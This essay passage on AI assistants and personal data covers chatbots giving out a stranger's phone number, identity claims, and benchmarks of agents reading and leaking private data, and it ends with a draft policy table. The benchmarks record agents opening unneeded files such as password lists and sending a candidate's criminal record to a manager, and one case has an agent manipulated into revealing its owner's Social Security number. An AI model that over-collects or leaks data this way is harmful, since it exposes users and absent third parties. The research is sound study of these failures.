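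A Spanish case later in the year shows how odd the errors can be. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer who got at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October. The first came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy, who then sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash listed his number as the pharmacy's. Others asked him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and where to take a car for cleaning. Gemini Flash was the source in most of the cases he could trace, and ChatGPT in one, which involved a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

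Nobody has established why the models kept producing this number, but *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, 2026) summarises the competing explanations. Fernando has had the line since 2021, and the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks it may once have appeared on business pages that ended up in the models' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests the models may have invented it, since they don't produce digits evenly at random and can repeat the same combination. Google also said it might be a hallucination, a false answer that a model makes up. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

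A rule against giving out private people's numbers wouldn't have helped Fernando, because the users had asked for the number of a pharmacy or restaurant. An assistant should give a business's number only when it has found it on a page that clearly belongs to that business, and otherwise link to the business's website. The mistake also exposed users' private information. One woman who thought she was writing to a clinic sent Fernando a question about a gynaecological treatment, along with her name and photograph.

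Novak, who writes for the technology site Gizmodo, tested five assistants by asking for his own number.

| Assistant | Novak's phone number | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a real number that he no longer has | Gave an old address, and the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles |
| Grok | Refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death | Noticed that he was asking about himself |
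| Claude | Refused, even when he said Novak had given him the number and he had forgotten it | Warned that sharing private contact details raises privacy concerns |
| Perplexity | Refused repeatedly | Gave his username on the messaging app Signal |
| Gemini | Refused | Suggested two email addresses that he has made public |

ChatGPT apparently found the number and address in a PDF of a freedom of information request that he had sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. He had given the agency his contact details so that it could reply, and they ended up online when the document did. ChatGPT did warn that it couldn't verify whether the number was still current, but that warning wouldn't help whoever has the number or lives at the address now.

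Novak also tried the search in reverse, giving the assistants a phone number that he shares freely and asking whose it was. Gemini named him correctly, and the other four declined to answer. This did him no harm, but an abuser could use the same feature to find out which friend or refuge had just called their partner.

This was one journalist asking about himself, so his results aren't enough to rank the products. Gemini's first answer is still a good example for the other products to follow, because it gave the asker a way to reach Novak that Novak had chosen.

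### When users say the data is their own

Suppose a user types in Maya's name and address and writes, "This is my own address, what is online about me?" The user may be Maya, who has just read about Fernando and wants to know what strangers can find. She has good reason to ask. Chen and colleagues argue that people who can't stop others from collecting their public traces at least want to know what has leaked, where it leaked from and how serious the leak is. But the user may also be a former boyfriend checking whether Maya still lives there.

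Maya's consent would be enough to justify looking up her information if the assistant could confirm that she was the one giving it. When she says she has epilepsy, the assistant doesn't need to check, because a false claim would only get the user advice that doesn't fit. But if someone else claims to be Maya and asks for her address, the assistant could give it to the person she least wants to have it.

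Even organisations with a legal duty to check identities sometimes fail to do so. For *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested 150 organisations by having Pavur request Knerr's data in her name, with her agreement. Of the 83 that held data about her, roughly a quarter handed it over without properly checking who was asking.

An expected-harm calculation can show when to believe a bare claim. Let *q* be the share of such claims that are false, *B* the benefit to an honest user of getting the data instead of a safer answer, and *H* the average harm of giving it to a liar. Answering is worthwhile when

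*(1 − q) × B > q × H*, or equivalently *q < B / (B + H)*.

Maya might ask an AI assistant what a recruiter would find about her career, or she might ask for the home address that people-search sites list under her name. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | Career summary | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to an honest user (*B*) | 5 | 5 |
| Average harm if the claim is false (*H*) | 10 | 10,000 |
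| Share of false claims (*q*) | 10% | 1% |
| Expected benefit | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 |
| Expected harm | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 |
| Highest acceptable share of false claims | 33% | 0.05% |
| Better choice | Answer | Withhold the address |

In this example, the assistant should believe the claim users make when they ask for the career summary, even though they lie ten times as often as users who ask for the address. For the address, one liar in 2,000 is enough to make answering a mistake. Even if a stalker could find the address with an ordinary search, and this removed nine-tenths of the harm that the assistant adds, the expected harm would be 10, about twice the benefit.

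The table also makes giving out the address look better than it is. Maya already knows where she lives, so she gains almost nothing from seeing her address, and the person who gains most is the impostor. The share of false claims would also rise above 1 percent once people learned that saying "it's mine" unlocked an address. Grok was therefore right to keep refusing after it identified Novak's request as being about himself, though it could have offered him other help.

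Alternatively, the assistant can answer yes or no without giving the data itself. This works well for broad questions, such as whether any people-search site lists an address under the person's name. It is risky if the user supplies an address and asks whether it is the right one, because a stalker could keep guessing until the assistant says yes. The assistant should answer the broad question but decline to confirm a particular address.

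The assistant can also direct the user to removal tools, which help an honest person and give an impostor very little. Google's "Results about you" tool looks for search results that contain contact details the user has entered, so someone who doesn't already have the address can't use the tool to find it. California residents can use a state website to send a deletion request to every registered data broker at once. The assistant can list the opt-out pages of the main people-search sites without saying which of them has Maya's address. These tools would be especially valuable to a woman who has moved to escape a violent partner, and would give her most of what she needs even though the assistant doesn't know whether to believe her.

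Removal tools for websites can't take a number out of a model. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) starts with someone who finds that a model has memorised their address and naturally asks it not to disclose it. *Whiteout* is right that this only helps if the request has an effect. A promise made in an ordinary chat wouldn't stop the model from giving the address to a stranger who asks tomorrow, so the assistant should give the user the provider's privacy request form. Petrini points out that Fernando can use his GDPR rights to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number.

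Verifying the user's identity would allow a fuller answer, but it works much better for some data than for others. A provider can check whether the user controls an email address or phone number by sending a code to it, although an abusive partner who has Maya's phone could read the code. Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their details appeared in a data breach, already asks for this kind of proof before showing results from sensitive breaches, such as those of dating sites. A home address is harder to verify. The name on an account is weak evidence, since many people share a name and anyone can type in someone else's. A passport would be stronger evidence, but the provider would then hold a sensitive document just to tell Maya what strangers can already see. Verification is therefore worth offering for email addresses and phone numbers, while for home addresses the assistant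 should rely on the broad yes or no and the removal tools.

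## Handling personal data found in tool results

In the cases so far, somebody chose to bring the data into the conversation. Maya told the assistant about her epilepsy and her brother's debt, and a user who asks an assistant to look someone up has at least decided whom to ask about. When an assistant searches an inbox, nobody chooses which personal data it brings in. Maya has forgotten most of what is in her inbox, and the colleague who emailed her the sick note had no reason to expect that software would read it.

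An inbox also mixes different people's data. Suppose the colleague emailed Maya the sick note, and Maya mentioned in her reply a seizure she had in the spring. The thread now holds health data about both of them. A rule based on who told the assistant can't separate Maya's data from the colleague's, because neither of them told the assistant anything.

The assistant can open every email in Maya's inbox, including the thread, because she can, but that doesn't mean either of them may pass the contents on. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, and that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. The limit on the sick note isn't written down, but Maya and her colleague both take it for granted that the note is for arranging cover.

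Researchers have paid little attention to people in the colleague's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that end up involving other people. Of the 123 instances of involvement it records, only 8 came about through information in the user's emails, files or messages.

### What to search

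Maya asks an AI assistant to email a client an update on a project. The assistant could search the past few weeks of her messages for the project's name, or it could pull up everything her team has sent her this month. Both searches would find the answer, but the second would also bring in birthday plans and complaints about the boss. Even a careful search can turn up personal data, though. The narrow one still returns an email in which a colleague says that testing on the project will slip while they are off sick.

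A query can also give data away. If the assistant checks the new testing date in a project tracker that another company runs, it needs to send the name of the task but not the reason for the delay. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and found that 81 to 88 percent of their tool calls included private data that the tool didn't need. When told to protect privacy, the models still included such data in 36 to 76 percent of calls. Li and Xu then put a program between the model and the tool to remove the unneeded details or make them more general. Over 307 calls, this cut their measure of exposure by 81 to 92 percent and left every call valid. Newer models may send less, but a separate check works well here because a tool's description shows what it needs. OpenAI instead gives its models four checks to make before a tool call.

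### What to open

The search results show the sender, subject and first lines of each email. The assistant should open the colleague's message, since it may contain the new testing date, but leave the attachment closed. Opening the sick note as well would collect more personal data than the task requires.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured how often agents over-acquire. Their benchmark, published in June, has 1,182 invented cases in 16 domains, such as healthcare, finance and legal services. For each case the researchers decided in advance what information the task required, and made sure that the agent could finish without going beyond it. Nobody in the cases tried to trick the agent. The cases cover seven kinds of behaviour:

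| Behaviour | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | A staff roster, which reveals a doctor's medical leave, during a check on a patient's blood sugar | 217 |
| Opening an unrelated file whose name advertises secrets | A file of hospital passwords, during a similar check | 158 |
| Opening a second version of the requested document | A spreadsheet that reveals an offshore fund, next to the loan report the user wanted | 145 |
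| Reading outside the requested period | A patient's whole history of vital signs, when the user asked for today's | 138 |
| Requesting every field in a record | A patient's ID number and home address, along with two lab results | 218 |
| Opening a file marked confidential | A judge's notes, during a review of a case file | 163 |
| Gathering evidence for a sensitive inference | Purchases that suggest a pregnancy, when the user asked about loyalty points | 143 |

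Agents received sensitive data they didn't need in 7 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was lowest for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4. In one case much like Maya's, the user wanted to email a colleague a project update, and Claude Sonnet 4 opened a file of server passwords while working on the task.

Llama's low figure is less impressive given that the model completed only 54 percent of the tasks. Models that completed more tasks generally also over-acquired more (rank correlation 0.82 across the ten models). But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86 percent, and GPT-5.1 over-acquired in only 21 percent of cases, so an agent can evidently do the work well without reading everything it can reach.

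The researchers used a strict standard, treating any reading that would only have helped confirm an answer as unnecessary. A careful human assistant might open a second file to double-check a date. But that doesn't justify opening a password file, and the researchers counted only cases where the extra reading turned up sensitive data. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

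Instructions helped only partly. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave five of the models a prompt that listed protected kinds of data, such as health and financial records. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 21 to 12 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48 to 36 percent, but all five models' rates stayed above half their original level. The researchers therefore also recommend limiting what tools return. A developer could have the email tool return only the text of a message and withhold attachments until the assistant requests one by name. This would protect the sick note even with a model that handles personal data poorly, and it would barely inconvenience Maya.

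Anything the assistant opens may also contain text meant to redirect it, such as an instruction to forward the thread to a stranger, and such text has no authority over the assistant.

### What to keep in the working context

Many tools return more than the assistant needs. If Maya's email tool attaches the sick note automatically, the diagnosis enters the assistant's context, which is the text the model works from. The software around the model can remove the note once the assistant has the return date. The assistant also shouldn't save the diagnosis to memory, since it can open the email again if Maya asks about cover the next day.

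A developer who checks only an assistant's final message will miss many privacy violations. In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) followed information through every stage of 62 tasks for an invented user, Emma. In one task, she asks her assistant to tell her manager she is ill, and her calendar and email return details of fertility treatment along with what the assistant needs. Across seven models, 24 to 40 percent of final messages revealed something they shouldn't have. When the researchers also counted Emma's instructions, the assistant's queries and the tools' responses, they found a violation in 82 to 94 percent of tasks.

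The higher range overstates how often the assistants were at fault, since it includes cases where Emma said too much or a tool returned too much. It also depends on how violations are detected. With GPT-4.1, a language model judge found violations in 92 percent of tasks, but a keyword search found them in only 61 percent. Even 61 percent is well above the rate in the final messages, so much of the excess data was in the pipeline but not in those messages.

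An assistant can later reveal data that stays in its context. After each *PrivacyPeek* task, Zhang, Han and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked a pointed question about the sensitive fact. In 46 percent of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had retrieved a protected fact the task didn't require and then revealed it when asked. These answers aren't necessarily leaks, because the person asking might be entitled to know, as Maya is entitled to read the sick note. But if she next asks for a message telling the whole team why testing has slipped, the assistant might give the diagnosis as the reason, and the team isn't entitled to know it.

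### What to write

The client needs the new testing date. A short reason might be polite, and "someone on the team is away" would usually be enough. If the client knows that only one person does the testing, even that reason would identify the colleague, so the assistant could just write that testing has moved to next week. Maya's seizure doesn't belong in the update either, even though it is her own data.

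People seem to tolerate detail better than identification in this situation. In a study by Guo, Xu and colleagues of messages that pass on private information, recipients were more willing to accept detailed messages about someone else from an AI agent than from a person, provided the messages didn't identify whom they were about. The analysis was exploratory, and recipients have less to lose than the person discussed, so the result doesn't show that the colleague would agree.

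Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 recent agents make such choices. Each agent combines a model with the software that runs it. Their benchmark, *AgentCIScope*, came out in October and has 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. The tasks contain 2,771 pieces of information that the agent should keep from certain recipients. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 agents completed more than 93 percent of the tasks, so the lower leak rates didn't come from refusing tasks.

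In one task, GPT-6 Astra acted for a recruiting coordinator who wanted to update an engineering manager on job applicants. The agent read a document and an email thread about them, then sent the manager an email that included a background check note saying one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager was entitled to know about the applicant's experience and progress in the hiring process, but not his criminal record. The agent had some excuse, because the researchers had reworded the request to put pressure on it. The request asked for the source's own wording on anything that affected where a candidate stood, which arguably includes a pending background check.

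The researchers reworded the other tasks in similar ways and kept only those that made another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, leak. The leak rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but are probably well above what ordinary users would see. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 percent of tasks in Claude Code but 43.6 percent in OpenClaw, another agent program, so a company can't rely on a model's score without testing the product it built around the model. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks that leaked at least once rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

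The agents protected explicit identifiers much better than contextual information. On average they leaked 17 percent of credit card details and 29 percent of US Social Security numbers, compared with 77 percent of booking details and 85 percent of personal preferences. A preference is harder to recognise as private than a card number because it can look like a helpful detail. Part of the gap may also come from the labels. A person who checked a sample for the researchers thought some of the preferences were fine to share with hotel staff, who could use them to look after a guest.

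The agents also leaked medical information less often than general personal data. An assistant might therefore leave the diagnosis out of Maya's update but tell the client that her colleague has been struggling since a house move and now works only in the mornings. A filter for medical terms would miss those details, and the colleague might mind sharing them as much as sharing the diagnosis.

An assistant can also leak information simply because it appears next to what the user wanted. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone named Nora a status update from the user's to-do list. It sent her all 12 items, including those about the vet and the dry-cleaner. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential HR information about three of the user's staff into an update for a colleague.

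A separate filter that removes sensitive text from finished drafts worked badly in their tests. It cut leaks from 38 to 10 percent of tasks, but the share of messages with all the necessary information fell from 63 to 23 percent. The filter had no information about the task, so it also removed details the message needed. In Maya's update, it might delete the fact that testing is late.

### Whom to send it to

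The assistant has to know who will receive a message before writing it. Goel and Gurevych had three models name the recipient and list what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. When the models attempted a task, their leak rate fell from 52 to 16 percent, and the share of messages that contained everything necessary rose from 63 to 86 percent. Thinking about the recipient seems to help a model decide what to include as well as what to leave out.

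The assistant should then start a new email to the client. If it forwards the colleague's thread with a summary on top, the client can scroll down, read about Maya's seizure and open the sick note. *AgentRaft* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to email an order's total cost to a tax address. Attaching the full invoice would fulfill the request but also reveal personal details that the recipient doesn't need.

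Group addresses need a check as well. A project channel may include the client, a subcontractor and someone who left the team in June. Guo, Chen and colleagues found in pilot tests that naming an existing group as the destination could lead an agent to treat everyone in it as an insider. If Maya asks for the update to go to "the project group", the assistant should look at who is in it and check with her first if it includes people she may not have had in mind.

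### Whether to tell Maya what it found

When the draft is ready, the assistant should tell Maya that it changed the testing date because her colleague is away until Tuesday, and that it left the absence out of the email. She can then correct the date or add something the client already knows. The assistant doesn't need to repeat the diagnosis, because Maya already has the note and might be sharing her screen.

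Discoveries unrelated to the task are harder to handle, but most should go unmentioned. Suppose a shared calendar suggests that another colleague is interviewing for jobs elsewhere. That is a guess about someone's private plans, and Maya might act on it as if it were true. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe research in which agents combined traces from messages, emails and calendars to infer sensitive things about people the user knows. An assistant that volunteered such inferences would be spying on everyone who writes to Maya, without her having asked it to.

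But the assistant can also fail Maya by saying nothing. Suppose the search turns up an unread message from a lender, only because the message shares a word with the project's name. The lender writes that Maya's brother has named her as guarantor for a loan and that she has until Friday to object. The email contains her brother's financial data, but it is addressed to her and concerns a debt she might have to pay. The assistant should tell her about it, even though she asked only for a project update.

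The assistant has an even stronger reason to speak up if the colleague has sent a second unread message saying that they can't see a way to go on. It should tell Maya immediately and leave the update until later. The colleague wrote the message for Maya to read, so pointing it out only helps it reach her. The assistant can offer a crisis line or an emergency number, but it shouldn't contact the colleague's family or employer on its own, because Maya knows far better whom the colleague would trust.

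Sometimes the assistant should tell the user it found personal data without revealing the data. If the project folder holds a spreadsheet of everyone's salaries, Maya's access to it is probably a mistake. The assistant should stop reading and tell her, without disclosing any salaries, that the file seems to be open to people who shouldn't see it, so she can report the problem.

The assistant should speak up when its answer would otherwise mislead Maya, or when she could prevent serious harm or loss. It should give her the fact and its source, without adding guesses or details she doesn't need. If a supplier's latest invoice has a different bank account from the earlier ones, the assistant should tell Maya before she pays, but it shouldn't suggest that the colleague who approved the invoice is a thief.

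This should apply only to what the assistant comes across while doing its task. Any email could contain an emergency, so a broader rule would give the assistant a reason to read everything, and the colleague would lose the protection of careful searching every time Maya asked for anything. The assistant will miss some emergencies under this limit, but Maya can still read her own email.

Developers will probably have to tell assistants explicitly to report personal news such as the lender's email. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seldom told their users about messages meant for another AI unless the users had asked for such reports. Those messages weren't personal news, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how an assistant would handle the lender's email.

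### Whether the tests separate Maya's data from her colleague's

Neither *PrivacyPeek* nor *AgentCIScope* shows whether agents protect users' data better than other people's. Zhang, Han and colleagues break down their results by behaviour and domain, but don't report separate rates for users and other people. Many of their cases involve patients or customers who aren't the user. In one, a check on a woman's loan application turned up another applicant's immigration status.

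Guo, Chen and colleagues come closer, because they record whom each protected fact is about and which participant the agent is working for in each task. But they report leaks by type of information, application and law, not by data subject. Hussain and colleagues make a similar complaint, that most earlier benchmarks consider one data subject or don't distinguish between the people involved.

Users' own data can leak too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent whose fictional owner had a Social Security number and bank details in his emails, with nothing marking them as secret. Someone else got the agent to disclose both. One case isn't enough to tell whether users or other people are at greater risk.

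An overall leak rate can hide a large difference in how often assistants leak other people's data. Suppose a test contains 800 private facts about users and 200 about other people. One assistant leaks 80 facts about users and 120 about other people, while another leaks 160 and 40. Both leak 20 percent of the facts overall, but the first leaks 60 percent of those about other people and the second only 20 percent, so Maya's colleague would have good reason to prefer the second.

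The same problem affects the finding about identifiers. If the preferences in *AgentCIScope* mostly belong to other people and the card numbers mostly to users, or the reverse, whose data it is could explain part of the gap between the two categories. Guo, Chen and colleagues could check this with the records they already have. Until someone does, a developer shouldn't take a low overall rate as evidence that an assistant protects absent people.

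A developer can still decide how the assistant should behave. Whose data it is should make no difference when the assistant searches, opens files or clears its working context. The client's update requires neither Maya's seizure nor her colleague's diagnosis, so the assistant has no more reason to look for one than the other. It should matter when the assistant writes to someone else, and labels recording where each piece of data came from could help it tell the user's data from other people's. If in doubt, it can ask Maya whether to mention her seizure, but it should leave out the diagnosis unless the client has a good reason to know.

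## Writing the rule

Neither OpenAI's *Model Spec* nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a plain rule that an assistant should treat a user's own data differently from other people's. OpenAI's rules depend mainly on where the information came from and, since October 2026, more explicitly on who will receive it. Anthropic's depend on whose instructions the model should follow and whose interests it should weigh. Both documents handle Maya's epilepsy fairly well but are much less clear about her brother's debt and her colleague's sick note, so a developer who wants a consistent policy has to add to them.

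### OpenAI's three provisions

In the "Protect people's privacy" section of the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. Whether something is private depends partly on context. For example, the model should provide the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number, because even people in public office expect a personal number to stay private. The model should also refuse to help a user who has a list of Acme Corp employees find their home addresses and social media profiles.

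OpenAI makes an exception for transforming content that the user supplied, such as by translating, summarising or reformatting it. In its example, a user pastes in an alumni directory and asks for it in a different format. The model should reformat it, even though it is full of names and contact details, because the user already has that information. OpenAI still expects the model to use common sense and not help with anything harmful or illegal.

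For both the Acme list and the alumni directory, the user wants the names and contact details of people who know nothing about the request. The verdicts differ because the user supplied the alumni details, while the model would have to find the Acme ones. A rule based on whose data it is would treat the two requests alike.

A provision with the heading "Do not reveal privileged information" deals with what the model passes on. Privileged information includes hidden instructions, material that a developer has marked confidential, and users' sensitive details, such as passwords and card numbers. Before any significant tool call, and before sending a message to anyone but the user, the model should make four checks:

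1. List the privileged information that the action would share.
2. Decide whether the task really requires sharing it.
3. Decide whether the recipient is authorised to have it, given the context.
4. Consider what could happen, and whether the people with a stake in the information would object.

If the model is unsure, it should decline or ask the user. OpenAI accepts that some tasks require sensitive details, such as health information when the model books a doctor's appointment. The checks resemble contextual integrity because they cover the type of information, the recipient and the reason for passing it on. The data subject appears only in the last check, as one of several people who might object.

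### How OpenAI's rules have changed

The May 2024 draft already contained the rule on private information, but OpenAI has since changed how it wants models to treat content that users provide. In the draft, it told models never to refuse to transform or analyse such content, and to assume that users had the right to provide it. By 2025 it expected models to help in general, within the limits of common sense. The change matters for requests like Maya's for a timeline of her brother's evenings. She provided every fact in it, so under the 2024 wording the model would have had to compile it.

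Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses the February 2025 version, which classed sensitive personal data as restricted content. Models could transform such data if the user supplied it but couldn't supply it themselves, so this classification also depends on where the data comes from.

OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. For personal data, the main addition is a passage on context, meaning what the model knows from memory, past conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the passage's central sentence: "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The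 model should weigh the benefit of using a fact against the risk that the fact is out of date, has been misread or would reach the wrong audience. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it shouldn't claim to have forgotten something unless it knows it has.

OpenAI itself now uses the term "contextual integrity". In its example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the model must not reveal the pregnancy in the draft. According to *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026), the message asks the colleagues to change restaurants. The pregnancy could well be why she wants a different restaurant, so the model may need to use it when suggesting one but must still keep it out of the message. This rule is about who receives the information, and it would correctly have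 kept Maya's epilepsy out of the email her assistant sent to her manager.

The example, though, is an easy case about the user's own secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He is right about the pregnancy example, since hardly anyone would think colleagues need to know about a pregnancy to change a booking. A message in which a user reveals her brother's debt to their parents, who are about to lend him money, would have taught a model more. KIberblick advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of ChatGPT's memory, but this is not one of OpenAI's rules.

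OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI uses to measure how closely the models follow it.

### Anthropic's categories

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, divides everyone and everything in a conversation into principals and non-principals. The principals are Anthropic, operators and users, and Claude usually trusts them in that order. Non-principals include other people, other AI agents and "conversational inputs" such as documents and tool results, whether the user shared them or Claude fetched them.

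These roles determine whose instructions count. Claude should treat an operator's instructions as an employee treats a manager's, following them without demanding reasons as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. An instruction inside an email doesn't have that authority. This protects users from attackers, but developers have to apply it carefully. Suppose Maya's colleague wrote "please keep this between us" above the sick note. Claude doesn't have to obey that line as a command, but the line is very good evidence of the terms on which the colleague shared the note, so Claude should respect those terms. OpenAI also gives tool results no authority, so its models need the same distinction between commands and evidence.

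The roles also affect how much each person's interests count. Anthropic's example is a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An assistant should treat Maya's brother in roughly the same way, although Anthropic illustrates this duty mainly with people who are in the conversation, and the brother isn't.

Users get one explicit protection. Claude should not help an operator act illegally against them, for instance by collecting their data without authorisation or violating their privacy, whatever the operator instructs. If an airline told Claude to question passengers about their health and secretly build profiles from the answers, Claude should refuse. This protection covers Maya as a user but not her brother, for whom Claude has to rely on Anthropic's general guidance about harm.

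In that guidance, Anthropic lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, along with others such as access to information, and doesn't rank them. It also lists factors that make a harm more or less serious, including whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. This is as close as Anthropic comes to a rule about the data subject, since Maya can accept a risk for herself but not for her brother. But consent is one factor among many, and none of the constitution's hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, is about privacy.

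### Other developers

Google and Meta publish rules that depend more on whose data it is, but the rules are for the people who use their models. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids collecting, disclosing or inferring private information about individuals without the legal right to do so.

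Such policies give a company grounds to close an account but don't specify how a model should answer Maya, who has probably never read them. A policy that depends on legal rights is also hard for a model to apply during a conversation, because the same request can be lawful for a sister and unlawful for an employer.

### Maya's data under both sets of rules

Both companies' rules let the assistant use Maya's epilepsy diagnosis to help her plan her medication. OpenAI's four checks also keep the diagnosis out of the email about Thursday, because the manager doesn't need it, but allow it in her request for day shifts, which depends on it. Anthropic's rules lead to the same results less directly, by asking Claude to respect preferences that users might not think to state. Most people would rather not have an assistant tell their manager about a diagnosis.

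OpenAI's rules clearly allow advice and summaries about the brother's debt, since Maya supplied the facts. They are less clear about a message to the family group chat. OpenAI's examples of privileged information don't clearly include a relative's secret, and its models treat the user as authorised by default. The model might therefore treat Maya's request as sufficient permission. Or it might apply the check about who would object, find that her brother would, and refuse to draft even a vague message asking the family to call him. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would weigh his interests against hers, which is sensible, but a tester couldn't work out from those rules what the result should be.

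The sick note exposes a larger gap, because OpenAI's checks concern what a tool call would share, and opening an attachment shares almost nothing. An assistant could pass all four checks and still read every private document in Maya's inbox. The new passage on context restricts what the model uses and mentions once it has the information, but not what it collects. Anthropic classes the note as a conversational input, but it classes a letter from Maya's own neurologist the same way, so the assistant can't tell from the category whose health a document describes.

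A developer starting from either document would therefore have to add limits on what the assistant reads, a way to handle users' requests to pass on other people's secrets, and a rule on saving facts about people who can't see or correct what is saved.

### A draft rule

The defaults below apply the conclusions about Maya, her brother and her colleague to similar cases. "Files" includes inboxes and calendars, and "web" includes facts a model learned in training.

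| Source | Data subject | Act | Recipient | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or files | User | Use in a reply | User | Use whatever improves the answer, without a warning about privacy |
| User or files | User | Disclose | Someone else | Include what the user asked for or the recipient needs; ask if a detail might help but the user might mind |
| User | Absent third party | Use in a reply | User | Use it fully, but don't present guesses as facts |
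| User | Absent third party | Disclose | Someone else | Give the least detail that serves the purpose, and let the user approve the text |
| Files | Anyone | Search and open | Assistant | Open only what the task requires |
| Files | Absent third party | Use in a reply | User | Answer the question and leave out the rest |
| Files | Absent third party | Disclose | Someone else | Leave it out unless the recipient has a good reason to know |
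| Web | Absent third party | Look up | User | Give what belongs to the person's public role or meets an honest need; withhold private people's home addresses, personal numbers and movements |
| Web | Someone the user claims to be | Look up | User | Answer if a false claim would do little harm; otherwise offer removal tools |
| Any | User | Save | Later conversations | Save useful facts, but ask before saving sensitive ones |
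| Any | Absent third party | Save | Later conversations | Save only what concerns the user, unless the user asks for more |

The assistant should treat an inference the same way as the facts it is based on, except that it shouldn't save the inference or send it to anyone unless the user has confirmed it.

Three exceptions override the table:

1. If someone faces serious harm or loss, the assistant can tell the user what it has found, or help the user tell a person who can act.
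2. If the absent person agreed to a use, or shared the fact so that people would act on it, the assistant can use it in that way.
3. If the user wants to spy on, humiliate or coerce someone, the assistant shouldn't help, even if the table allows each step.

The exception for serious harm covers the lender's email about the guarantee, and it lets Maya give an ambulance crew her brother's medical history. It applies to facts the assistant already has and doesn't let it search for more. Otherwise Maya could get into her brother's bank account by saying she feared for him.

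The exception for agreement covers the niece with the peanut allergy. The assistant usually has to take the user's word that somebody agreed. That is reasonable when Maya says her brother is happy for the family to know about the debt, but not if a man says his former wife has agreed to let him have her new address.

The ban on spying and coercion depends on the user's purpose, which a model can misjudge. It allows a reporter to expose fraud and a woman to record her partner's threats, although both are collecting facts that somebody would rather hide. The assistant should look for signs of spying or coercion in the request, such as secrecy, a threat, or an interest in parts of someone's life that have nothing to do with the user.

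If a case is still unclear, the assistant should keep to what the user already has. It can discuss the doubtful detail with the user, but it shouldn't send it, save it or look up more. Maya can correct a clumsy reply a minute later, but nobody can take back a sent email. This tie-breaker rarely blocks a task, because the assistant can usually send the message without the doubtful detail. It favours users over absent people, and it will fail when a user means to do harm with facts they already have. An assistant can do little about that, because such a user could act without its help.

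### Facts about two people

The table assigns each fact to one data subject, but many facts have two. Suppose Maya has lent her brother £4,000, and a mortgage adviser asks about money that other people owe her. The loan is part of both their finances. When a fact describes both the user and someone else and is going to anyone new, the assistant should follow the row for the absent third party. Here, it should tell the adviser that a relative owes Maya £4,000, without mentioning his name or the gambling. If the adviser needs the name for the application, the assistant can add it.

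Clinics routinely ask patients about illness in the family. If Maya's form has a question about relatives with epilepsy and an aunt has it, the assistant should include "aunt, epilepsy". The clinic has a good reason to know and will keep the answer confidential, and it doesn't need the aunt's name. If the assistant followed a simple rule against sharing other people's diagnoses, it would leave this out and make Maya's care worse.

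Sharing the colleague's sick note with someone new can also be legitimate. If the payroll office needs the note to arrange sick pay and Maya's job includes forwarding it, the assistant should send it only to payroll.

### Who may change a default

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and whose data it is matters more here than OpenAI's privacy rules suggest. Users can't change root rules, but they can explicitly change user-level defaults. Even hints from context can override guidelines. A developer has to decide which level suits each row of the table.

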